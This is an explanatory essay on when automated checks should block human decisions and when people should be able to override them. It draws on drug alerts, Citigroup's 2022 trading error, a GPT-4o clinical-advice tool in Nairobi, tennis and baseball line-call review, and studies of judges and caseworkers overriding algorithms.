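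It is hard to say whether blocking the orders prevented more harm than it caused. Many patients can take both drugs safely if someone monitors their clotting and adjusts the dose, so letting an order through may do little harm on average. But a delay in treating a clot or a serious infection can be fatal. The trial's main measure counted orders, not bleeds, so it doesn't show which harm was greater. It would count a harmful delay as a success if a clinician gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed and didn't reorder it within ten minutes.

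Such harm seems to be unusual among drug alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, an October 2025 review of 69 studies, reports that almost all found better prescribing, and most of those that looked at patients' health found a benefit there too. Besides the Philadelphia trial, it highlights an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical wound infections rose after the hospital introduced the alert.

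### How often clinicians are right to dismiss an alert

Most drug alerts are much easier to dismiss, and clinicians usually dismiss them. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, dismissed 92.2 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites dismissal rates between 49 and 96 percent across health systems, with a median of 87 percent.

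The force of the alert makes a large difference. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published in August 2026, compares alerts at three levels of force in a specialist hospital.

| Level of alert | Flagged prescriptions | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

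Some of this difference probably comes from the prescriptions themselves. The hospital set the alert level by type of problem. Many questions about whether a drug suited the diagnosis led to reminders, while most dose and quantity problems led to warnings. Clinicians may agree more readily that a dose is wrong than that a drug is unsuitable. Only a trial that varies the force of the alert for the same problem, as Strom and colleagues did, can separate the effect of force from the effect of problem type.

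Clinicians can dismiss an alert and still heed its warning, so a high dismissal rate does not show that they are careless. In Medina, the most common reasons physicians gave were that they would monitor the patient (33 percent) or adjust the dose (27 percent) as recommended. These physicians accepted the warning and prescribed the drug anyway, but said they would take a precaution. Their responses are counted as dismissals, although the alert may have worked as intended. The physicians may not have taken the precaution, however, since choosing a reason from a list is also the quickest way to close an alert.

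Many alerts are also correct about the drugs but unhelpful for the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), pharmacists rated most of one hospital system's alerts as appropriate in content but found that many were not relevant to the patient's situation. The December 2025 review describes a large academic medical centre whose clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92 percent of these clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75 percent and made clinicians more willing to accept them.

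If 92 percent of alerts are insignificant, a clinician who dismisses 92 percent of them could be making no mistakes, but the dismissal rate alone doesn't show which alerts the clinician dismissed. If eight alerts in 100 matter and a busy clinician dismisses 92 without reading them, the clinician will dismiss about seven of the eight important ones on average. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how dismissing alerts can become a habit, an example of the cry-wolf effect.

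A hospital has to remove the poor alerts before making the rest harder to dismiss. If it made all 48 hard to dismiss, clinicians would have to deal with about 44 insignificant ones per admission, and some patients would wait for drugs they needed.

### How Citigroup's trader created a $444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms behave in UK markets, reconstructed the events in FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of large financial firms, did the same in PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

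A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling a basket of shares. The spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system, which had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 companies in 13 countries.

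The trader then checked the total and saw the expected number. That field multiplies the units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 65 concerned hard vetoes and the rest soft ones. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. At two seconds per line, reading the whole list would have taken 24 minutes. The trader overrode all 646 soft vetoes with one click.

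The most useful warning was at the bottom. It came from a soft veto on any basket worth more than $100 million, but it stated no value because the system could not calculate one without the missing price. Two checks offer much less protection than they seem to when they depend on the same data, and here one broken data feed disabled both the trader's own check and the warning that should have caught the mistake.

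A final pop-up asked the trader to confirm the order and correctly showed the value of what remained after the hard vetoes, about $196 billion. The trader had already checked the total and believed it was right, and clicked "OK" despite the figure.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard vetoes in the order system stopped some | 58 | $248 billion |
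| The trading system rejected some because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended some after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system used an algorithm that splits an order into small pieces and sells them over the day, which limited the damage. Even so, it sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

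The staff responsible for catching the error missed it. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had noticed the error at 09:07, when a risk display showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction, and cancelled the order three minutes later after several attempts.

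### The hard veto that London lacked

Citigroup's order system in London had no hard veto on the total value of a basket. The same desk in New York had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. Such a limit would have stopped all 349 orders before any reached the market. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the incident.

London's hard vetoes applied to each company's shares separately, with a limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares. Much of the basket got through because its average order was worth about $1.3 billion, which was below the limit. The trader had meant to sell about $166,000 of each company's shares. Within days Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million.

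Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. At 15 percent, the control stopped only eight orders. A lower threshold would have stopped more, but only after prices had begun to fall.

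The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling early. The PRA's case covered four years in which its supervisors and the firm's auditors repeatedly pointed out weak trading controls. Both regulators criticised the pop-up and the lack of a veto. The FCA thought a well-designed pop-up would have given the trader a reason to pause and review the order.

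A better pop-up is still necessary, because a $4 billion limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed an extra zero in the correct field, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and only the soft veto at $100 million could have caught it. The warning would have needed to state the total in its first line, and perhaps to ask the trader to retype the intended value. The hundreds of lines about individual shares were unnecessary.

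### A language model that checks clinic visits

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a system that checks decisions that have no such obvious limits. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its instructions include Kenyan guidelines and details of what Penda's clinics can offer. Most patients at these clinics see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice.

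An earlier rule-based system had raised Penda's adherence to certain national guidelines from 40 to more than 90 percent within a year, but it covered only some common conditions. The first version of AI Consult could comment on any case, but clinicians had to click a button to run it, and they used it in about 60 percent of visits.

The version in the study runs without a request. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, the tests, the diagnosis or the medication, the model reads the record so far and returns one of three signals:

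- **Green:** a tick appears, and the clinician carries on.
- **Yellow:** a bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to read the advice.
- **Red:** a pop-up appears, and the clinician must view and acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red signal, the clinician can change the decision or leave it as it is. The signal is therefore a mild soft veto, since the clinician can override it without giving a reason or getting a second opinion.

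Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to adjust the threshold for a red signal. Gaps in the patient's history at first triggered far too many red signals, so Penda made that rule more lenient. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still trigger a red signal.

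### What changed in the clinics

The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. For the others, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see which signals it would have shown.

To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much rarer errors were with AI Consult from March onwards, and how often the physicians found an error after each final signal.

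| Part of the visit | Fall in errors with AI Consult | Errors after a final red | After yellow | After green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. Errors were common by the physicians' standard, so the system avoided the low base rate that causes so many false alarms in drunk-driving detectors. Clinicians still had to use their own judgment, because physicians found nothing seriously wrong with about a third of the treatments that ended in red and found errors in about a third of those that ended in green. For tests, the colour had no clear relationship with errors.

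Two physicians scoring the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also judged visits only from the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote a median of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care, especially for the history, where errors fell most. The drops in wrong medications and incorrect main diagnoses are harder to explain this way.

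Clinicians did not respond much to the red signals at first, and 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with at least one unresolved red. Penda then made the system faster, appointed clinicians at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and showed each user how often they left a red unresolved and how they ranked. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. During the first month, before most of these changes, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance.

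Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first signal for some part of the record was red also fell, from 45 to 35 percent, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that the tool taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model rates well, which is useful only to the extent that its ratings are correct.

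Clinicians can override a red alert, but ranking them by how many they leave unresolved puts pressure on them to comply. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left almost none unresolved. Many of the alerts that clinicians did leave unresolved were attached to acceptable treatment, so some of those who always complied may have changed plans that were fine. A manager who wants clinicians to remain free to override alerts would do better to review a sample of the overrides than to count them.

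The benefit to patients was uncertain. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.

Penda and OpenAI ran the study together. OpenAI paid for it, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The physicians did not know which group each visit came from, which protects against some bias, but a trial run by outside researchers was still needed.

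### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published such a trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

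The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, a large effect to expect from a tool that gives advice.

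A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with AI Consult more highly than those of clinicians without it. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the first study may have come from that study's early problems or from the effort to make clinicians comply.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, providing evidence that most figures on dismissed drug alerts lack. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4 percent of cases. At least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians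 who had followed the advice at least in part, and who may have fixed one problem but left another.

Clinicians in Nairobi were often wrong not to act on a red alert, whereas those at the American centre with 48 alerts per admission were mostly right to ignore theirs. This is some reason to make the red alerts firmer, perhaps by requiring a short explanation for leaving one unresolved. But it doesn't justify hard vetoes, because 42 of the 1,000 would then have pushed clinicians towards advice that the panel thought unsafe or inappropriate. Newer models than GPT-4o may well make fewer such mistakes, but a hospital would have to check this before removing clinicians' ability to override an alert.

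### When a hard veto is justified

A hard veto is easiest to justify when nobody doing the job could have meant the order. No trader sells $444 billion of shares to offset a risk of $58 million. Such an order is almost certainly a mistake, and a computer can detect it without any information about the client or the market. Blocking a correct order would also do little harm, since a trader who wanted to sell $5 billion of shares could enter them as two baskets. Prescribing has similar cases, such as a dose a thousand times too high because someone confused milligrams with micrograms.

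The Philadelphia alert stopped orders that clinicians seem to have intended. Most clinicians in the control group went ahead with the flagged order, whereas the Citigroup trader cancelled the basket after discovering what it contained. Prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic is often unwise, but a clinician can have a good reason, such as a serious infection that other drugs would not treat. The rule could identify the two drugs perfectly but could not determine whether the patient needed both.

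This distinction is a better guide than the seriousness of the possible harm. The hospital study from August 2026 recommends mandatory alerts for all contraindications, meaning drugs that a patient's condition or other treatment makes unsafe. A hard veto suits the contraindications that have no exceptions. Others are strong presumptions that a specialist may have good reason to set aside, and a hospital that treated both kinds alike could repeat the delays in Philadelphia.

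A language model can take account of more circumstances than a list of drug pairs because it reads the clinician's notes, but it may misjudge them. One Penda clinician complained of red signals for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The model also lacks any information that nobody has written down. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. She found it when she heard a whoosh in the child's chest. The tool helped by getting her to look again, which did not require the power to block her.

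When an error would be dangerous but the clinician has the facts needed to decide, a hospital can require a second person, such as a pharmacist, to agree to the order. The clinician then cannot push the order through alone, but the patient can still get the drug. This works only if the pharmacist answers within minutes, day or night. A three-day wait would do the same damage as a veto that nobody could lift.

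## Umpires whose calls a machine can reverse

The physicians who rated clinic visits in Nairobi often disagreed about whether a clinician had made an error. Errors are easier to identify in tennis, because a ball lands either in or out and cameras can record where. Some tournaments had the cameras before they let players use them to contest calls, so researchers can compare officials' first calls from before and after the change to see whether the possibility of being reversed affects them.

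The systems in this section measure the ball's position and apply a fixed rule to it. An umpire cannot override a reversal, so the reversal works like a hard veto applied just after the decision. The tennis and baseball systems described first review a call only when a player challenges it. At Wimbledon in 2025, the machine made the line calls itself.

### How tennis officials changed their calls

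Hawk-Eye combines images from six to ten cameras to reconstruct the ball's path. Its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm for a tennis ball 67 mm wide. Top tennis tournaments began using it to review calls in March 2006. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if it failed. A large screen showed the result to the stadium.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues studied 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them from tournaments without review, in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2026). Hawk-Eye's records showed where each ball landed but not what the officials called, so they inferred the calls from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, an official had wrongly treated it as in. They used records of challenges to recover the calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed, and checked their method against video of 43 matches.

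When their calls could be reviewed, officials called more of the closest balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The first change narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and the second falls well short. Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence of a shift. The change in the error rate just outside the line differs by 14.5 points from the average change up to 40 mm inside it, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

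The study found no sign that officials became careless once a machine could catch their mistakes. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The error rate fell by about two points for balls landing between 20 and 100 mm from the line, but rose by 7.3 points for serves landing within 20 mm.

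Earlier versions of the study stressed a fall in mistakes, and *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) still cites it for that finding. The evidence in the November 2026 version is much stronger for a change in the kind of mistakes than for a change in their number.

The comparison is limited because matches were not randomly assigned to have review. Nearly all the tournaments without it came earlier, and a larger share of them were in the tour's top tier. The data do not identify the officials, so the researchers could not track individuals from the old system to the new. Shots were about as fast and as close to the lines in both groups, and a leading official told the researchers that umpires' training, positions and instructions had not changed substantially. When they compared only tournaments that appeared in the data both with and without review, the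 14.5-point difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

### Why officials might prefer one mistake to the other

The two mistakes have different consequences when a Hawk-Eye review reveals them. If an official lets play continue after a ball lands out, a successful challenge usually gives the challenger the point at once. If the official wrongly calls a good ball out, play stops and a reversal cannot restart the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or order a replay. That ruling can start another argument, and an unsure official can avoid the risk by calling the ball in.

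The officials' later calls in the same match partly support this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they became more likely to call close balls in, and after it reversed an "in" call, they became less likely to. Each extra reversal of an "out" call was associated with a response 8.9 points larger than the response to a reversal of an "in" call. But some of these responses could follow any challenge, even one that upholds the official's call. When Almog and colleagues subtracted the shift after upheld calls, both kinds of reversal still had an effect, but the difference between the two effects could easily have been due to chance.

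Officials may also have learned from review that they were stopping too many rallies by wrongly calling balls out. Before review, they made that mistake more often than they wrongly called balls in, and afterwards the two mistakes were about equally common. Learning this would have led them to call more balls in even if nobody minded the arguments. A simple wish to avoid reversals fits less well. Hawk-Eye reversed 34 percent of mistaken "in" calls and only 22 percent of mistaken "out" calls, so officials who cared only about the number of reversals would have had reason to call more balls out.

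### What review is worth when people respond to it

An organisation that is thinking of buying a review system might take a record of past decisions and count the errors the system would have corrected. Almog and colleagues show how this can mislead. Let *E*₀ be the share of calls that officials get wrong without review, *E*₁ the share they get wrong at first with review, *r* the fraction of those errors that review corrects, and *w* the loss from an error that stands. If putting a corrected call right costs nothing, the saving per call from one type of error is

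*rE*₀*w* if officials behave as before, and

*E*₀*w* − (1 − *r*)*E*₁*w* if their behaviour changes.

The table applies both formulas to balls within 100 mm of the line, using the raw error rates from the study.

| Per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| First-call errors with review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Errors left after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
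| Reduction expected from old behaviour | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Actual reduction | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, review is worth about 32 percent more than officials' old behaviour would suggest. Most of the extra value comes from officials making fewer mistaken "out" calls in the first place. The 32 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on a fall in total first-call errors that was indistinguishable from chance after adjusting for differences between the matches.

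Review is worth less than expected when the error that becomes more common is sufficiently more harmful than the other, which in this example means that a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. Suppose it does ten times as much, with losses of $4,000 and $400. Review then saves about $83 per close call when calculated from old behaviour, but $74 when calculated from actual behaviour. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week in 2007, or $80 per close call if a court has 625 a week. The tournament would buy the system based on the first calculation and reject it based on the second, even though fewer errors remain than the first predicts.

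Correcting a wrong call can also do harm. If dealing with the reversal does as much harm as leaving the error alone, reversals bring no net benefit, and review can be worthwhile only if it improves the officials' first calls.

The losses in these examples are invented, and the organizers of a tennis tournament may not care much which kind of mistake officials make. In medicine, a missed disease and a needless treatment can do very different amounts of harm. A hospital that tested a veto only on old prescriptions would not learn whether clinicians respond to the veto by avoiding the orders it blocks and making other mistakes instead.

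### Baseball's challenges

In baseball, the umpire behind home plate judges every pitch at which the batter does not swing. The pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone, and otherwise a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players challenge these calls through its Automated Ball-Strike system. The batter, pitcher or catcher must ask immediately, without help from a replay, and a screen then shows where the pitch went. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right, so a failed challenge may leave the team unable to correct a worse call later.

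The machine's strike zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* gives its width as 17 inches, the width of the plate. Its bottom is at 27 percent of the batter's height and its top at 53.5 percent.

The Associated Press article *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges during the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and that the system reversed 5,686 calls. Catchers succeeded with 59 percent of their challenges, batters with 49 percent and pitchers with 40 percent. Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto won 81 percent of his, the best rate among catchers with at least 75 challenges.

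Players challenged only calls they thought were wrong and worth contesting, so the 54 percent is not the umpires' overall error rate. Lee and colleagues found that players left many wrong calls unchallenged and seemed to rely more on what they could see immediately than on the exact edges of the zone. A review system that waits for a request can correct only the errors that somebody notices, which is also why most of the mistaken calls in tennis stood.

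Lee and colleagues then examined how umpires responded, using 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. For each edge of the strike zone, they estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes and how sharply they switched. An umpire can move the switching point without getting better at telling two nearby pitches apart.

In 2026 the switching point moved towards the machine's zone by more than expected from the trend of earlier years, especially at the bottom and outside edges. The sharpness of the switch stayed close to its trend. Among fastballs of the most common type that passed within three inches of an edge, umpires called strikes on 25 percent of those outside the machine's zone, down from an average of 42 percent in 2015 to 2025, but they still called balls on about 15 percent of those inside it. For changeups, a slower pitch, the second kind of mistake rose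 from 13 to 18 percent. As in tennis, umpires seem to have changed which way they leaned on close calls more than how well they saw them.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the threat of reversal. The league changed the definition of the strike zone in the same season, so umpires had reason to call a different zone even without challenges. Many of the earlier calls counted as mistakes only under the 2026 definition. Every umpire also came under review at once, so there was no unreviewed group for comparison.

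Individual reversals give more direct evidence. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game than umpires whose calls the system had upheld. After it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but this could have been chance. Lee and colleagues could not detect either effect at the start of the umpire's next game, though they may have missed small effects. Clinicians in Nairobi seemed to change their habits over months, but they also had coaches and a ranking.

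Umpires may respond to pressure from challenges as well as to the reversals themselves. Almog and colleagues report that *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos and others, shows that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' decision thresholds within a game. This would fit the tennis results, where officials seemed more reluctant to make calls whose reversal caused more trouble.

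### Wimbledon without line judges

*Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of how the league developed its system, reports that 47 percent of fans preferred challenges, 30 percent preferred human umpires alone and 23 percent wanted full automation. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with a fully automated system that used more than 450 cameras across 18 courts, according to RNZ (2025). A chair umpire still ran each match.

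On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game at 4–4 in the first set of her match against Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed beyond the baseline, but the line-calling system made no call. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play, consulted the review official and ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the game, although Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

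The organisers first said that an operator's error had deactivated the system for that point. Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error* reports that they later said the system had been off on one side of the court for the whole game and had missed three calls. Helwerth had made the first two of those calls himself without knowing that the system was off.

Helwerth was also the person best placed to correct the third missed call. He had seen the ball land out, and calling it out would have given Pavlyuchenkova the game. But Wimbledon no longer had line judges who might have confirmed his view, and it had scrapped its old replay review. Associated Press (2025) gives the lack of replay review as the reason he ordered the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova could protest but could not formally challenge the call. Under the earlier system, a line judge would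 have made the first call and a player could have asked Hawk-Eye to check it, so a single failure was less likely to leave a point without a decision.

The failure was hard to notice because the system announces only balls that land out, so it is silent both when a ball lands in and when the system is switched off. A warning light on the umpire's chair could distinguish the two cases if it showed whether the cameras were actually tracking the ball. A light that showed only the position of a switch could mislead the umpire, as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

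After an investigation, the organisers told Sky Sports that they had changed the system. Another error brought new criticism within days. Stopping staff from switching off the tracking during play would prevent a repeat of the Centre Court mistake, but cameras and software can fail in other ways. The chair umpire would still need to know at once if the system stopped working and have clear authority to call the ball without it.

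## When a human should be able to override the veto

The Centre Court dispute was easier to settle than most, because the umpire had seen the ball land out and the machine was off. In most disputes, the machine is working and has flagged the operator's decision as wrong. Whether the operator should be able to override the veto depends on how often the machine is right when the operator still insists. That can differ a lot from how often its vetoes are right in general, since people who realise they have made a mistake usually give way.

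### What insistence reveals

Let *q* be the share of vetoes that are right. Operators insist against a share *a* of the right vetoes and a share *b* of the wrong ones. As before, *L* is the harm when a wrong action goes ahead and *C* is the harm of stopping a right one. Allowing overrides does more good than harm when

(1 − *q*)*bC* > *qaL*, or equivalently *C*/*L* > *qa* / ((1 − *q*)*b*).

In a hypothetical system, 90 of every 100 vetoes are right. If operators contest 20 percent of the right vetoes and 90 percent of the wrong ones, they contest 18 right vetoes and 9 wrong ones. Two thirds of the contested vetoes are right, so allowing overrides reduces total harm only if a wrong block does more than twice as much harm as a wrong action. If operators instead contest 60 percent of the right vetoes, 54 of the 63 contested vetoes are right, and a wrong block must do more than six times as much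 harm.

The table gives the total harm for each design in this example, leaving out the time that operators spend on overriding.

| Design | Harm per 100 cases the machine judges wrong |
|---|---|
| No veto | 90*L* |
| Hard veto | 10*C* |
| Soft veto, operators insist against 20% of right vetoes | 18*L* + *C* |
| Soft veto, operators insist against 60% of right vetoes | 54*L* + *C* |

If operators override 20 percent of correct vetoes, a hard veto does the least harm when *C* is below 2*L*, and a soft veto does the least harm when *C* is between 2*L* and 72*L*. Above 72*L*, the machine should not block the action at all. If operators override 60 percent of correct vetoes, a soft veto does the least harm only when *C* is between 6*L* and 36*L*.

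If operators insist equally often whether the veto is right or wrong, *a* and *b* cancel out and the ratio is nine, the same ratio at which having no veto becomes better than having a hard one. An override used this way is never the best design, because an operator's insistence gives no information about whether the veto is right.

*L* and *C* should describe contested vetoes, which may be unusual. A sober parent with an injured child will insist harder than a sober driver on the way to the shops, so the average harm of a wrong block is probably higher among contested vetoes than among all vetoes.

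### What a demand for reasons must achieve

A designer can make overriding harder by requiring a reason or a second person's approval. Suppose 90 of 100 vetoes are right, and operators insist on overriding 60 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones. They then dispute 54 right vetoes and 9 wrong ones, a ratio of six to one. If a tedious form makes two thirds of them give up, regardless of who is right, the counts fall to 18 and 3, and the ratio stays the same. The form stops many wrong actions, but only by bringing the soft veto closer to a hard one, which operators can't override.

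Making an override harder improves the ratio of correct to mistaken overrides only if it discourages mistaken operators more than correct ones. Requiring a written reason might do this. A doctor who chose a risky drug because nothing else will treat the infection can say so in a few words, while one who overlooked the risk may notice it when trying to explain the order. Choosing a reason from a list is a weaker check, and a single click, like the one that cancelled 646 soft vetoes at Citigroup, is weaker still.

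Requiring a second person's approval can screen out more of the unjustified overrides. If that person approves 20 percent of the 54 unjustified requests and 90 percent of the 9 justified ones, about 11 unjustified and 8 justified overrides go through. The ratio of unjustified to justified falls from six to 1.3. This works only if the second person judges each case independently, because a colleague who approves everything leaves the ratio at six and adds a delay.

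### Whether overrides help in practice

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city uses a points system, which it derived from past cases, to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. The system recommends release or detention, and the judge is free to disagree.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if they are equally skilled. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 70 with the lowest scores had gone free instead. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, but because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate it from the results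 of more lenient judges.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges chose no better than at random. These results held for missed court dates and new arrests separately. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, notes that the sample had only 62 judges, so the group that did better was about six people.

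*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) also found that human overrides did worse on average. A car parts retailer used software that recommended which products to remove from stores. It followed the software in some randomly chosen stores and let its merchants decide in the others. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because past sales are a poor guide to demand for a new product and the merchants knew something about the market that the data did not yet show.

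*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how call workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a model, trained on past referrals, that scores the risk to each child from 1 to 20. The workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. If the model's score for the risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval. This resembles a soft veto on closing the case, which the supervisor can override.

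For more than a year, a fault fed the model some wrong data. Workers closed 34 percent of all referrals labelled mandatory, but 43 percent of those that carried the label only because of wrong data. They also caught scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated referrals they followed up and 15 percent of the rest.

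The difference between 34 and 43 percent is useful but modest. If nine in ten of the labels were right, workers must have rejected about 33 percent of the right ones, and the rule gives a ratio of 6.9. If workers had rejected labels at random, the ratio would have been nine. This calculation probably understates the workers' skill, because it counts a label as right if the computer used the correct data, even though a worker could have had a good reason to reject it, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

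### What separates good overriders from bad ones

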